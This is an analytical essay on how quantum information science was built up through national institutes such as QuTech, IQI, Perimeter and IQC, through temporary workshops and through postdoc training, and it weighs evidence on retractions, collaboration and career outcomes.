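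Even so, QuTech's most famous early result was in basic physics. In 2015 Bas Hensen, Hanson and colleagues played the 75% game with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart on the Delft campus. Earlier experiments, including Aspect's, had left loopholes. In some, the players were close enough for a signal to pass between them. In others, the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. The Delft team closed both loopholes at once and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. The team's links between distant qubits were also a step towards a quantum network, so the physics and the engineering goal happened to need the same equipment.

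### The Majorana retraction

Kouwenhoven was looking for Majorana states, the basis of the qubits for which Baugh's team at IQC wanted a better material. Theory predicts that these states can appear at the two ends of a thin semiconductor wire that touches a superconductor in a magnetic field. In 2012 his group published evidence for them, which the paper's title described only as "signatures". NWO-I's *Minister Kamp announces setting up of QuTech Institute* (2013) called this tentative result the "discovery of the Majorana fermions" and made it part of the public case for a national investment.

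In 2018 Hao Zhang, Kouwenhoven and colleagues reported much stronger evidence in *Quantized Majorana conductance*, in Nature. Conductance measures how easily current flows. At the end of a wire with a Majorana state, it should equal exactly $2e^2/h$ at very low voltage (a resistance of about 12,900 ohms), where $e$ is the charge of an electron and $h$ is Planck's constant. It should also stay at that value when the experimenter slightly changes the other settings, whereas imperfections in the wire can produce almost any value. The team reported that the conductance reached the predicted value and stayed there as they changed the settings. By then Kouwenhoven was working for Microsoft, which wanted to build its quantum computer from Majorana qubits.

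Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, former members of Kouwenhoven's group who had moved to other universities, asked for the original data and found that the paper did not match it. The team had corrected some of the data unnecessarily without telling readers, and had left out part of the range it measured. When it reanalysed the full data on the right scale, the conductance did not settle at the predicted value. The team retracted the paper in March 2021. Four outside physicists who investigated found no sign of fabrication. They thought the team had been carried away by excitement and had not taken enough care to avoid fooling itself, which is easy to do in this type of research.

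The setting probably made the mistake more likely. The group could adjust a device in thousands of ways while looking for one number, and its leader, his employer and his institute would all gain if it appeared. Unlike someone paid to find out whether Majorana states exist, a company that plans to build computers from them needs the answer to be yes. Still, blaming Microsoft would be too simple, because nobody showed that it had asked for a particular result, and ambitious physicists at ordinary universities also see what they hope to see.

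Outsiders were able to correct the mistake because they knew the technique and had jobs elsewhere. A country that put all its experts on a method into one institute with one corporate partner would have had fewer people in a position to object. However, QuTech had never relied solely on Majorana qubits. Hanson, Vandersypen and DiCarlo each had a different approach, and their work continued.

The retraction did not deter the government either. QuTech's *QDNL awarded 615 million euro from Netherlands' National Growth Fund* (2021) reports that a month later the fund awarded €615 million to the national programme in which QuTech is a main partner. The independent commission that reviewed the proposals had probably done most of its work before the retraction.

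### The case for concentration, and its costs

The argument that national centres make larger projects possible is a good one. No professor could assemble 12 quantum computers, and few could combine four kinds of solid-state qubit with a staff of engineers. The argument that they support longer projects is also fair. Singapore's scheme allowed 15 years and the Dutch agreement ten, while Canada's federal awards to IQC have usually lasted two or three.

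Governments pay for this to gain national advantage, though. British officials wanted prosperity and national resilience, and the Dutch wanted to strengthen their leading position. Britain intends to remain a leader, and Austria believes it already has a leading role worldwide. They can't all be right, and some of the money surely duplicates work in another country. Duplication has some scientific value because it gives critics somewhere to work, but no minister has given this as a reason for the spending.

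Concentration also gives the director's judgement more influence over the field. Ekert had wide interests, and Zeilinger cared about the foundations of quantum mechanics. A director with narrower interests and the same budget could have kept a small country's researchers on one approach for a decade.

All four governments concentrated their money on groups that were already productive. Deutsch and Ekert had been working at Oxford for years before EPSRC's first large award, Zeilinger's teleportation experiment came six years before IQOQI, and Delft had four strong laboratories before QuTech. Singapore took the biggest risk, but its seminars had been running for nine years and it hired a famous director. These centres are therefore good evidence that a state can enlarge a field, but much weaker evidence that it can start one.

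The four differed in who chose the questions and in what happened when the first money ran out:

| Centre | Who chose the research questions | First large public commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Individual professors, then hub leaders with national targets | £10.5 million over five years from 2004, shared by nine organisations | No programme on that scale for about five years, then three successive hubs |
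| Vienna and Innsbruck | Senior scientists in each city | An institute of the national academy from 2003 | The two sites became separate institutes |
| Singapore | Ekert and his group leaders, and since 2025 a national strategy too | S$158 million from 2007 | A smaller core grant in 2014, a compulsory exit in 2022 and national status in 2025 |
| Delft | Partners set engineering goals, and professors chose the type of qubit | €135 million for 2015–2025, with the second half depending on a review | A positive review in 2019, then a share in the €615 million programme |

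Delft had the clearest arrangement. Everyone knew from the start that an evaluation would decide the budgets for 2020–2025, and QuTech passed it in March 2019, with time to plan (QuTech's *Appendix financials*). Oxford's arrangement was the worst for young researchers, because a five-year gap is longer than most postdocs. None of the four centres has closed, but this is partly a selection effect, since centres that closed early did not become well known.

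Renewal usually changed the centres' work. Oxford's hubs took on more industrial partners, Singapore's centre became responsible for coordinating a whole country, and a programme meant to create companies replaced Delft's original agreement. Quantum Delft now lists four spin-offs from QuTech, along with partnerships with Fujitsu, Intel and Microsoft. Austria's institute has changed least. It belongs to an academy that existed long before quantum computing and does not have to justify the subject again every five years, which may be why some of its physicists can still study what quantum theory means.

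## The view that temporary gatherings and existing departments suffice

Between 1984 and 1997 researchers invented quantum key distribution, teleportation, the factoring algorithm, error correction and fault tolerance (computing reliably with parts that make errors). None of them worked at a quantum information institute like those that donors and governments later founded. Sceptics of such institutes think that clever people with ordinary jobs made the discoveries, and that all they needed from anyone else was an occasional reason to meet.

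| Result | Date | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum key distribution | 1984 | IBM, University of Montreal |
| Theory of teleportation | 1993 | IBM, University of Montreal, École Normale Supérieure, Technion, Williams College |
| Factoring algorithm | 1994 | Bell Labs |
| Error-correcting codes | 1995–96 | Bell Labs, Oxford, Los Alamos, IBM |
| Fast search algorithm | 1996 | Bell Labs |
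| Proof that large computations can tolerate errors | 1996–97 | Hebrew University, Los Alamos, Landau Institute |

Oxford comes closest to an exception. Ekert and Deutsch's group there already had a name, but it had hardly any staff. The Landau Institute, where Kitaev worked, covered theoretical physics in general.

A broad laboratory can even have an advantage over a specialised one. After Shor and Steane published their codes, groups at Los Alamos and IBM searched by computer for a shorter one, and each found a code with five qubits. Shor could see that the code had a structure but could not identify it, so he decided to count its symmetries. He asked Neil Sloane, a colleague whom an institute for quantum information would probably not have hired, how to do this, and Sloane gave him a sample program from his own research. The code had 5,160,960 symmetries, as many as the object Sloane was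 studying, and the two sets turned out to be the same. This led Shor, Sloane and two colleagues to a general theory of quantum codes, which Daniel Gottesman discovered independently.

However, company laboratories, which were not much like university departments, contributed to five of the six results in the table. Shor thought his work on the discrete logarithm was so unlikely to succeed that he told nobody about it, but his job at Bell Labs let him try. The history is therefore better evidence for giving good people secure jobs and leaving them alone than for relying on departments, which were reluctant to hire in the subject.

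### Talks, conferences and a beach

In October 1979 Gilles Brassard was swimming off a beach in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where he was due to speak at a computer science symposium. Charles Bennett, whom he had never met, had seen his name on the programme and swam up to talk about Wiesner's quantum banknotes. The ideas they discussed that afternoon led to the first published paper on quantum cryptography, and their collaboration later helped to produce quantum teleportation.

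Shor first heard of quantum information in the late 1980s, when Bennett gave a talk at Bell Labs and mentioned the open problem of proving rigorously that his key distribution was secure. Shor thought about it for a while and gave up, but in 2000 he and Preskill found a simple proof. Another visitor, Umesh Vazirani, spoke there in 1992 about what a quantum computer could do in theory. Shor was intrigued but found the example contrived, and began looking for a real problem. Neither visit can have cost much more than travel and a meal.

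The conferences were small too. About 50 people attended the 1981 Physics of Computation Conference at MIT's Endicott House, and none of them worked on the subject as their main job, according to IBM Research's *Celebrating the 40-year anniversary of the Physics of Computation Conference*. In May 1994, a month after Shor discovered his algorithm, the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico held a workshop on quantum mechanics. Shor couldn't go, so Vazirani presented it. Science News' *Shor’s code-breaking algorithm inspired reflections on quantum information* quotes Ekert telling the workshop that quantum cryptography would solve the problem of keys that a quantum computer could break. Rolf Landauer of IBM objected that quantum computers seemed to have no way of tolerating errors, and Shor had his first answer to that objection a year later. One workshop thus covered the threat to encryption, a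 defence against it and the main reason to doubt that anyone could build a quantum computer.

Ekert's talk in Boulder that August came about in a similar way. According to NIST, Daniel Kleppner, an atomic physicist at MIT, had heard him speak at the university and recommended inviting him. Ekert expected to have to persuade the atomic physicists, but he told NIST, "I felt I was preaching to the converted." Within a year, David Wineland's group in Boulder had built its two-qubit circuit.

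### Two weeks' work for nine people: Turin

The Institute for Scientific Interchange in Turin ran annual workshops on quantum computation in the 1990s. At the October 1994 workshop, a group of theorists studied which simple operations would be enough for an experimenter to build a complicated operation on hundreds of qubits, as a quantum algorithm may require.

Barenco, Bennett and colleagues (1995), in *Elementary gates for quantum computation*, showed that any quantum computation can be built from operations on single qubits and the XOR gate, which flips the second of two qubits only if the first is 1. In ordinary reversible computers, by contrast, XOR gates and single-bit flips can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible operations on bits.

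A simple case shows how the method works. Suppose an experimenter wants to rotate qubit B by 90 degrees, but only if qubit A is 1:

1. Apply the XOR gate to A and B.
2. Rotate B backwards by 45 degrees.
3. Apply the XOR gate again.
4. Rotate B forwards by 45 degrees.

If A is 0, the XOR gates do nothing and the rotations cancel. If A is 1, the flips before and after step 2 turn the backward rotation into a forward one, so B rotates by 90 degrees in total. With longer sequences of this type, a laboratory that has mastered single-qubit operations and one two-qubit gate can in principle perform every possible operation on any number of qubits, although some would take impossibly long.

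The nine co-authors came from eight universities and companies in four countries, and no single employer at the time would have had all of them. They submitted the paper five months after the workshop and thanked the Turin institute for making possible the meeting "at which much of this work was performed." But workshops, like grants, can end, even when they are popular. This series started with a handful of people and grew every year until it no longer fitted into its venue, the Villa Gualino, and the organisers stopped holding it.

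### Months in Santa Barbara and Cambridge

The Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, now the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), invited people to stay for much longer. In 1996 it ran a programme on quantum computing, which included a conference from 15 to 18 December. The visitors included David DiVincenzo of IBM, who had also been one of the nine in Turin, and Daniel Loss, a physicist from Basel. The following month Loss and DiVincenzo proposed a new type of quantum computer in *Quantum Computation with Quantum Dots*, and both gave the Santa Barbara institute as an address.

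A quantum dot is a tiny region of semiconductor that can hold a single electron. The electron's spin can point up or down, so it can serve as a qubit. An electrical barrier separates neighbouring dots, and lowering it for a certain time makes their spins swap. If one spin is up and the other down, lowering the barrier for half that time leaves them in an entangled state, an equal superposition of swapped and not swapped. Two of these half-swaps, with some rotations of single spins, make an XOR gate. The dots could then carry out any quantum computation, by the Turin result.

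Loss and DiVincenzo admitted that they expected far less accuracy than theorists wanted, and that several laboratory techniques would have to improve first. Researchers in Delft and elsewhere have since built qubits of this kind. The collaboration needed someone who knew the theory of quantum gates and someone who knew solid-state physics, and a few months in the same building were enough for them to write up the proposal.

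DiVincenzo returned as one of five coordinators of a longer programme, which ran from 13 August to 20 December 2001. According to KITP's *Quantum Information*, the programme offered visitors offices, computers and housing, and helped those who stayed longest with travel and living costs. Visitors could bring their students and postdocs.

The Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge held a programme of almost fifteen weeks in 1999, which its organisers, Knight, Solovay and colleagues, describe in *Complexity, Computation and the Physics of Information*. About 100 people came to the workshop in the second week. The budget was "somewhat precarious", and the organisers managed only because a new European network held its first meeting there at the same time.

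Michael Nielsen, then at Caltech, spoke about converting one form of entanglement into another. Suppose two people in different cities share a pair of entangled particles. Each can act only on their own particle, but they can telephone each other. Physicists can describe the entanglement with a list of probabilities, where (0.5, 0.5) is the most that two qubits can have and (1, 0) means none. Under Nielsen's rule, the conversion is possible if and only if the largest number in the old list is no bigger than the largest in the new list, the sum of the two largest is no bigger than the same sum in the new list, and so on. The two people can therefore turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.9, 0.1) but can't reverse the change.

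Martin Plenio of Imperial College London presented a surprising way round this rule. The rule forbids turning (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), because the two largest numbers add up to 0.8 in the old list and only 0.75 in the new one. But if the two people borrow another entangled pair with the list (0.6, 0.4), the rule allows them to convert the combined state and return the borrowed pair unchanged, like a catalyst in chemistry.

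Nielsen and Plenio already had these results when they arrived to speak, so the workshop helped to spread them but did not produce them. Its effect on funding was clearer. At the workshop, many of the Europeans agreed to apply together to the European Union, which committed €16 million to the field, and nearly every senior participant joined the new collaboration. The organisers were judging their own event when they called it the year's most important in the subject, but the grant can be checked independently.

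Organisers have adapted the format for different purposes. In August 1997 DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and computer science in New Jersey, sponsored a three-day tutorial on the subject for computer scientists, followed by a two-day workshop. José Ignacio Latorre, who later directed Singapore's centre, has run a science centre at Benasque in the Spanish Pyrenees, where theorists work together for a few weeks. At the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a fixed group of members met for years. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, which opened in 2012, brings computer scientists together for a semester at a time and devoted one of its early programmes to quantum problems.

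### Do meetings cause collaboration?

Stories like these don't show that the meetings were necessary. Bennett and Brassard might have found each other anyway, and people who travel to Turin for a workshop are already looking for collaborators. Researchers in other fields have tested the question more rigorously.

In early 2012 Harvard offered grants of US$50,000 for research on medical imaging. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues had applicants attend one of three evening events, and randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40. For 45 minutes half the people in a room stood by posters of their ideas while the others walked round, then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had missed only the chance to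 talk in person.

Of 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28%) later applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (about 0.16%) of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms. The researchers estimated the increase at 75%. About 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so the increase amounts to about eight pairs. It was significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis, and the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or more than a doubling. All the participants belonged to one university system and were already looking for grant partners.

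Working in the same hospital was about three times as strongly associated with joint applications as sharing a room was. Supporters of permanent institutes could cite this, since it suggests that daily contact matters more than one evening. But colleagues in a hospital also share equipment and patients, and nobody assigned them to hospitals at random. Sceptics could also reply that a third of the effect is a lot for 90 minutes.

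*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same participants' publications for six years, after electronic badges had recorded who met whom. Pairs who talked later wrote more papers together if they shared some interests, but fewer if they were in the same field, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. The early quantum meetings usually had the better mix, because they brought together computer scientists and physicists who cared about the same few questions.

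The other test used the cancellation of the American Political Science Association's 2012 meeting in New Orleans. The association had already published the programme when Hurricane Isaac forced it to cancel with less than 48 hours' notice. Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, looked at how often people on the programme later wrote papers together. They compared this with the figures for the association's 2009–2011 meetings and for a similar conference in the Midwest that had gone ahead every year. If political scientists in general had started to collaborate less, the Midwest figures would have fallen too.

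They found that the cancellation reduced a person's chance of writing a paper with someone else on the programme by 16%. Their data covered 17,467 academics, far more than the Harvard experiment. They excluded pairs who were already presenting a paper together, and papers that appeared soon afterwards, which people had probably started before the meeting. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* gives the loss as 76 joint papers out of an expected 624, or roughly one for every 55 people on the programme. The lost collaborations were between different institutions, presumably because colleagues in the same department could meet without going to New Orleans.

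This estimate also has weaknesses. The meeting was also a job market, so the hurricane may have changed where some people went to work and whom they met there. Some co-authors on the programme had never planned to attend, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. A joint paper isn't necessarily a better one, although papers by pairs from the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked about five places lower. De Leon and McQuillin found in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

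Scattered researchers may gain the most from meeting. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes an economics paper which found that when travel became cheaper, collaboration increased, especially for very good scientists in weaker local environments, and projects became more novel. A quantum theorist alone in a physics department in 1995 was in much the same position, so gatherings probably help more in a young field than in political science. The experiments support the claim that gatherings help, but they don't show whether gatherings are enough.

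### Who pays between meetings

Everyone who wrote the Turin paper had a salary or a student's place somewhere else. KITP could offer visitors just a flat and a plane ticket because they had employers elsewhere. A student can't do a doctorate at a three-week workshop, and a postdoc whose contract has ended can't live on travel expenses. A conference was enough to get Kitaev noticed, but Preskill needed a grant to bring him to Caltech and an institute to keep him there.

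Existing departments can fill the gap only if they are willing to work on the subject, and some good subjects look disreputable. Around 1980 Shor heard Richard Feynman lecture on whether negative probabilities could explain the strange correlations between entangled particles. When Feynman later published the idea, he gave a different reason for being interested in it. Shor wonders whether he did so because quantum foundations seemed a disreputable motive. Shor thinks foundations is a bad topic for a graduate student, because new results are hard to find. But he has a gut feeling that it mattered that Feynman and Deutsch were both thinking about foundations when they came to quantum computing. Fewer people will work on such questions if only professors with tenure can risk it.

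The people whose opinions best support the sceptics may also have been generalising from their own good fortune. The 1999 committee preferred small science, but NSF lists all nine members of its steering group at IBM, NIST or established universities, so they already had what an institute would have offered a younger person.

Gatherings and institutes depend on each other more than they compete. Even a temporary programme usually needs a permanent host, because someone has to own the building in Santa Barbara and pay its staff. The speakers need employers too. KITP's *ITP Conference on Quantum Information* lists Preskill, whose institute was a year old, as the opening speaker at the December 2001 conference there. Gottesman had moved to Perimeter by the time he spoke at a 2004 meeting run by Gordon Research Conferences, which left the afternoon free for discussion. Perimeter and IQI also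 spent heavily on visitors, because a small permanent staff soon needs new people to argue with.

Workshops came before institutes, and that order seems about right. In 1994 the field had a few dozen experts, most of whom had jobs, and a donor could have done little better than to fund workshops. By 2001 a single workshop in Amsterdam attracted 150 people from 24 countries, according to ERCIM, a European network of computer science institutes. Successful meetings had drawn students into the subject faster than departments were creating posts for them, and the new institutes hired these people.

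## Where the postdocs, students and visitors went

John Preskill told Zierler that setting up IQI was probably his most important contribution to science, because so many of the people who passed through it became leaders of the field. Norbert Lütkenhaus similarly told Waterloo EDC, the region's economic development agency, that IQC transfers technology to industry mainly through "talent". But an institute that picks very good people will have successful alumni even if it does nothing for them, so their later jobs alone don't show that it helped.

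### Caltech's postdocs

IQI reported that 34 of its former postdocs had moved on to faculty jobs or staff scientist jobs at national laboratories by 2014, in its final report to NSF (reproduced on Grantome). Ten years later, Caltech's list *Former IQI/IQIM postdocs currently in faculty or senior research staff positions* had 80 names.

| Region | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 42 |
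| Canada | 6 | 8 |
| Europe | 9 | 20 |
| Asia | 2 | 6 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 |
| Middle East | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 80 |

The 2024 list is broader because it includes company laboratories, which employed 17 of the 42 people in the United States. Without those 17, the American share would have risen only from 38% to 40%. IQI had told NSF that its work would help keep the United States in the lead, yet in 2014 most of these former postdocs were working abroad. American taxpayers might object to that outcome, but it would suit a funder who only wanted the subject to spread.

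Calculating a success rate from either total requires the number of postdocs IQI had hired since 2000, but the figures for its last award include both hires and outcomes. Between September 2008 and August 2014, IQI appointed 25 postdocs, of whom 13 (52%) left for faculty posts. The other 12 were all still doing fundamental research in quantum information, at Caltech or elsewhere.

Some of the 12 had probably not had enough time to find a lasting research job. According to *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026), theorists in particle physics, a neighbouring field, take five to six years on average to go from a doctorate to a faculty post, and the number of openings varies a lot from year to year. Caltech's 2024 list includes 18 people who arrived between 2008 and 2013, five of whom worked for companies. The two sources may not count the same postdocs, but the final proportion in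 lasting research jobs was probably well above 52%.

### How much selection could explain

A fair comparison is hard to find. *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) found that 25% of mathematicians leaving postdocs went to tenure-track posts in departments that award doctorates. An NSF brief from the 1990s found that 34% of former postdocs across science and engineering held tenure-track posts. *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024) traced 45,572 careers in all subjects and found that 41% of postdocs left academia, so 59% became faculty.

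IQI looks worse than average beside that last figure because Duan and colleagues counted only people who had either reached a faculty post or left academia. Under the same rule, most of the 12 who were still doing research would be excluded, and IQI's success rate would be close to 100%.

None of these surveys gives a rate for physics alone, so NSF's 34% is only a rough guide. At that rate, eight or nine of IQI's 25 would have become professors, but 13 did. Chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in 20.

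Selection could easily account for the whole difference. Suppose that 34 of 100 postdocs will become professors wherever they work. A recruiter can't identify those 34 but can identify the stronger half of the 100, which includes 26 of them. If the recruiter hires at random from that half, on average 52% of the hires will become professors.

Preskill could probably choose better than that, since he says he had little competition for postdocs in the early years. Competition had grown by 2008, but by then IQI had a reputation.

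IQI may still have made a difference. Duan and colleagues found that people who wrote a highly cited paper as postdocs were much more likely to stay in academia, and that this seemed to matter more than having written one as a student. Those who changed topic moderately between doctorate and postdoc also did better as young professors, and IQI's mixed offices encouraged that kind of change. But these are only correlations, and more able people may both write better papers and feel freer to change topic.

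### Keeping people in the subject

The lack of competition is also a reason to give IQI some credit. If hardly anyone else was hiring in quantum information in 2001, some of the people IQI chose would otherwise have gone into another subject, such as particle physics or computer science, and might well have become professors there. Selection is a good explanation of why IQI's postdocs succeeded, but a weaker explanation of why they stayed in quantum information, which should matter more to someone trying to build a field.

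The success rate covers only 2008 to 2014, when Waterloo, Singapore and others were also hiring, so a postdoc whom IQI turned down in 2010 could probably have stayed in the field somewhere else. For the early years, when IQI may have mattered most, the evidence is mainly a list of names. Caltech's list has 18 people who clearly arrived between 2000 and 2004, and 14 of them were at universities in 2024.

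Some of them went on to train others, as Frank Verstraete did at Ghent and Guifré Vidal in Australia. By 2024 Verstraete was at Cambridge and Vidal at Google. Debbie Leung held a university research chair at IQC from 2015 to 2022. Stephanie Wehner, who came to Caltech later, in 2008, now runs a group in Delft. Barbara Terhal, from the early cohort, also works in Delft.

Six of the eight people in Canada on Caltech's list were in Waterloo, four at the university and two at Perimeter. IQI would have had a worse placement record with the same postdocs if nobody else had been building institutes.

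### Perimeter and IQC

Perimeter's master's programme had 116 students between 2016–17 and 2019–20. According to ISED, 86% of its graduates went on to doctorates, and 31% of those stayed at Perimeter. Few people take a master's degree in theoretical physics unless they already hope to do a doctorate, so the programme probably had more effect on where graduates did a doctorate than on whether they did one. Since 2015 it had supplied about two-thirds of Perimeter's doctoral students.

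Of the postdocs who left Perimeter between 2015 and 2020, 12% went into the private sector, in fields such as finance, data analysis and technology start-ups. Some of the other 88% must have moved to another temporary post rather than become professors. Perimeter hires in every branch of theoretical physics, and companies have less demand for string theorists than for people who can program a quantum computer.

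The accounting firm KPMG evaluated Perimeter in 2016 and interviewed eight of the institute's nine scientific advisers. The advisers said that young researchers were "more likely to be successful because of exposure to Perimeter" (Henderson 2016, *Perimeter Institute's research and social impacts get glowing review in KPMG report*). They may be right, but they were advising the institute they were praising, and they could not know how the same people would have done elsewhere.

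The Institute for Quantum Computing reports that it had awarded 432 degrees by March 2024, and that 30% of the graduates were working on quantum information in Canada. Among its former postdocs, 61% were in academia and 24% in industry.

Chris Ferrie earned his master's and doctorate at IQC and is now a professor in Sydney, where he works on automated ways to control quantum devices. He has also written sixty books, including *Quantum Physics for Babies*, because he could find nothing about science for his own small children. Rahul Jain, an IQC postdoc from 2006 to 2008, has since sent several of his students to the institute. IQC chose which alumni to feature, so these careers may not be typical.

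### What the visitors did

IQI had sponsored 190 visits by about 2008, 70 of them by graduate students. In the following six years it sponsored nearly 200 more, or about 33 a year, and a typical visit lasted a week or longer. IQC had an average of 139 scientific visitors a year from 2013–14 to 2019–20, and 86% came from outside Canada. ISED puts Perimeter's figure at 1,000 scientists a year, though this count seems to be looser and to include people who came for all sorts of activities.

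These numbers measure spending better than results. IQC's researchers told ISED that the visitor programme helped them find collaborators, but they worked most often with people at the University of Waterloo and Perimeter. Nearly 70% of IQC's publications had foreign co-authors. Visitors must account for some of those, but physicists also meet foreign colleagues at conferences and online.

Students may have gained the most from visiting. Verstraete, for example, visited as a student before he became a postdoc at Caltech. Such visits also help an institute choose its postdocs, because it learns more about a candidate from a month of conversation than from an application. That makes it even harder to tell how much the postdoc itself contributed to someone's later career.

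### The test nobody has run

A better test would compare the people an institute only just hired with those it only just turned down. Suppose a committee ranks 40 candidates and has money for ten. The tenth and eleventh are probably about equally good, and chance decides which one gets a post. If, over many such competitions, people just above the cutoff do much better than people just below it, the post itself probably helped.

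*The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, from the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, used a committee's ranking of applicants to compare those who won a grant to work abroad with those who didn't. Winning had no significant effect on whether they stayed in academia, how much they published or how often others cited them, apparently because the unsuccessful applicants found other ways to start a career.

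American biomedical fellowships did better. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Ginther, Larenas and Carter-Johnson, 2018) estimated that a fellowship from the National Institutes of Health raised the chance of winning a later research award from the agency by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. If a post at IQI raised the chance of a faculty job by as much, about two of the 13 professors would owe their jobs to it.

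Neither result applies directly to IQI in 2001. Unsuccessful Dutch applicants could look for another post in an established subject, whereas a quantum theorist who failed to get into Caltech had very few alternatives. The biomedical fellowships paid for people to work in existing laboratories rather than bringing ten of them together in one place.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for IQI, Perimeter or IQC. One obstacle is the small number of people involved, which is also a problem for AI safety fellowships. To reliably detect a rise from 34% to 42%, a study would need roughly 570 people in each group. At its rate of 25 appointments in six years, IQI would take more than a century to appoint 570 people. Several institutes would have to pool their old shortlists and trace everyone on them, including those who left research.

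Faculty jobs would not be enough to measure outcomes in such a study, because getting one could reflect a famous institute's name on a CV as much as the training there. Independent experts should therefore also read some of the work without knowing where each person had been. For a new field, the study should also record whether people stayed in it, which there was no particular reason to measure in the Dutch and American studies.

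### What company hiring has changed

Physicists rarely used to change sector. AIP's *Physics PhDs Ten Years Later* (2018) surveyed people who had received American doctorates between 1996 and 2001. Of those whose first job after any postdocs was academic, 91% were still in academia in 2011, though people in industry were harder to reach. In quantum information, even established professors such as Vidal have changed sector.

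The change among students is much larger. In 2017, 66% of IQC's graduates were in academia and 17% in industry, according to the Institute for Quantum Computing (2023). By 2024 the figures were 44% and 45%. These figures cover everyone who had ever graduated, so recent graduates must have shifted even more, unless many older ones also changed jobs. In a 2022 survey, 43% of students planned to go into industry and 26% into academia.

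People who go into industry don't always leave the subject. Audrey Dot worked at IQC in 2014 on splitting one photon into two. She then wrote machine learning software for a company that made smart thermostats, which would have counted as leaving quantum information. She now sets up quantum key distribution networks around Paris for Thales, a French technology company.

The academic route has become less attractive. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that the number of postdocs at American universities rose from 18,101 in 1979 to a peak of 68,500 in 2019, while their chances of becoming independent research faculty declined. *What's Another Year?* (Cheng, 2021) uses the careers of 156,089 people with doctorates to show that longer training lets scientists stay in academic research but considerably reduces their lifetime earnings. Scientists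 accept that loss more easily when they have no other way to work on their subject.

In 2001 there was often no other job in quantum information, so a postdoc could determine whether someone stayed in the field. Today, a donor who pays for one more postdoc in quantum computing will often be competing with Google or IBM for someone who would have stayed anyway. The same money probably makes more difference in quantum foundations, where companies have little reason to hire.

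## Do dedicated institutes speed up a field?

An institute can do excellent research without speeding up its field, because its researchers might have made the same discoveries elsewhere. Canada's federal government has evaluated IQC and Perimeter several times since 2013, and found plenty of evidence that the research was good but very little about what would have happened without the institutes. Economists have used comparison groups to study similar questions in other fields. Their results suggest that bringing researchers together helps, though probably by less than an institute's own figures imply.

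### What the Canadian evaluators did

Industry Canada's evaluators interviewed 38 people about IQC in 2013. Eight managed or helped govern IQC or the university, four were civil servants at Industry Canada itself, and eight were students. Another six took part in a scientific peer review, which drew on members of IQC's own advisory committee and on outside experts, including some at MIT and Caltech. The outsiders were enthusiastic and thought IQC was "driving the agenda" in several areas.

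A formal citation analysis was outside the scope of the evaluation, so the evaluators used the figures in IQC's annual reports. IQC published almost no papers in 2002 and about 180 in 2012. Citations of its work rose from about 4,000 in 2011 to about 9,000 in 2012. The evaluators didn't explain the jump, and a change in how IQC counted citations seems at least as likely as a sudden doubling of its influence. They also noted that a fifth of its papers from 2009 to 2012 appeared in prominent journals and conference proceedings, but IQC had chosen which ones counted as prominent. Worldwide publications in the field quadrupled between 2000 and 2009, so a new group of average quality would also have grown its output quickly.

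ISED's *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017) offers thinner evidence. KPMG, which carried out the evaluation, interviewed seven people: three of Perimeter's senior managers, two of its board members and two officials from the branch that managed its federal grant. Asked whether other organisations could have had the same impact, they said no. KPMG admitted that the interviewees might be biased but considered the problem minor. That seems doubtful, since all seven either ran Perimeter or managed its funding. For most of the performance questions, KPMG reused findings from an evaluation it had completed for Perimeter the year before.

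In one of those reused surveys, at least 83% of the researchers who replied in every field thought Perimeter had improved Canada's research capacity, but only 55% to 71% said their connection with Perimeter had improved their own research programmes. The lower figures are probably the better guide, because researchers know much more about their own work than about their country's capacity.

ISED's 2021 evaluation of both institutes was much more thorough. Its evaluators warned that many interviewees had an interest in the outcome. They also found it difficult to trace a discovery to ISED's money, or Canada's success in a subject to a single organisation, because both institutes have to raise money from other sources as a condition of the federal grant, their researchers can win further federal grants, and they work with people all over the world.

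| Evaluation | Interviews | Surveys | Citation evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQC, 2013 | 38 people | None | IQC's own counts |
| Perimeter, 2017 | 7 people | Reused from 2016 | Reused from 2016 |
| Both institutes, 2021 | 45 interviews | 59 professors, 143 students and postdocs | Share of papers in the world's most cited 1%, and total citations |

None of the three had a control group of similar researchers who had not joined an institute. KPMG looked for organisations against which to judge Perimeter's costs, but decided that no other institute was fully comparable.

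### From first to fourth

In the 2021 evaluation, 4.7% of Perimeter's papers were among the world's most cited 1%, compared with 2.2% for Canadian physics and space science as a whole. Canada ranked first in the world on this measure in 2019, and ISED reports that it would have ranked fourth without Perimeter's papers.

The 4.7% figure is good evidence that Perimeter's researchers do work that others use. But it doesn't allow a fair comparison with Canadian universities, because Perimeter hires only theorists and the Canadian figure covers all of physics and space science, where citation habits vary. It is also weak evidence about quantum information, which is only one of Perimeter's nine research areas.

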